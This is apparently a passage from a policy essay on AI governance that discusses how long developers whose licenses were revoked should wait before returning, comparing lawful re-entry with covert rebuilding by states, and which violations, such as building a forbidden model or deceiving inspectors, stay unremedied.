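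The waiting period must be short enough to make waiting more attractive than evasion. Over three years, a developer that returned lawfully after 12 months would have 24 months of work. A state that secretly rebuilt after each shutdown, taking six months to rebuild and three to be detected, would get only 12. If detection took 36 months, it would get 30, and the lawful route would look like the worse choice. A route back will therefore attract few states unless the regulator can also find successors quickly.

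Some faults may have no remedy. If the regime revoked the license because a particular model was too dangerous to exist, a new safety office would not change that, and the model should stay forbidden, though the developer could still earn a license to build others. Managers who deceived inspectors should stay barred for their full terms, even if the developer regains its license without them. The state should regain its place under any national quota when the developer gets its license, since otherwise the government would gain nothing from helping the developer reform.
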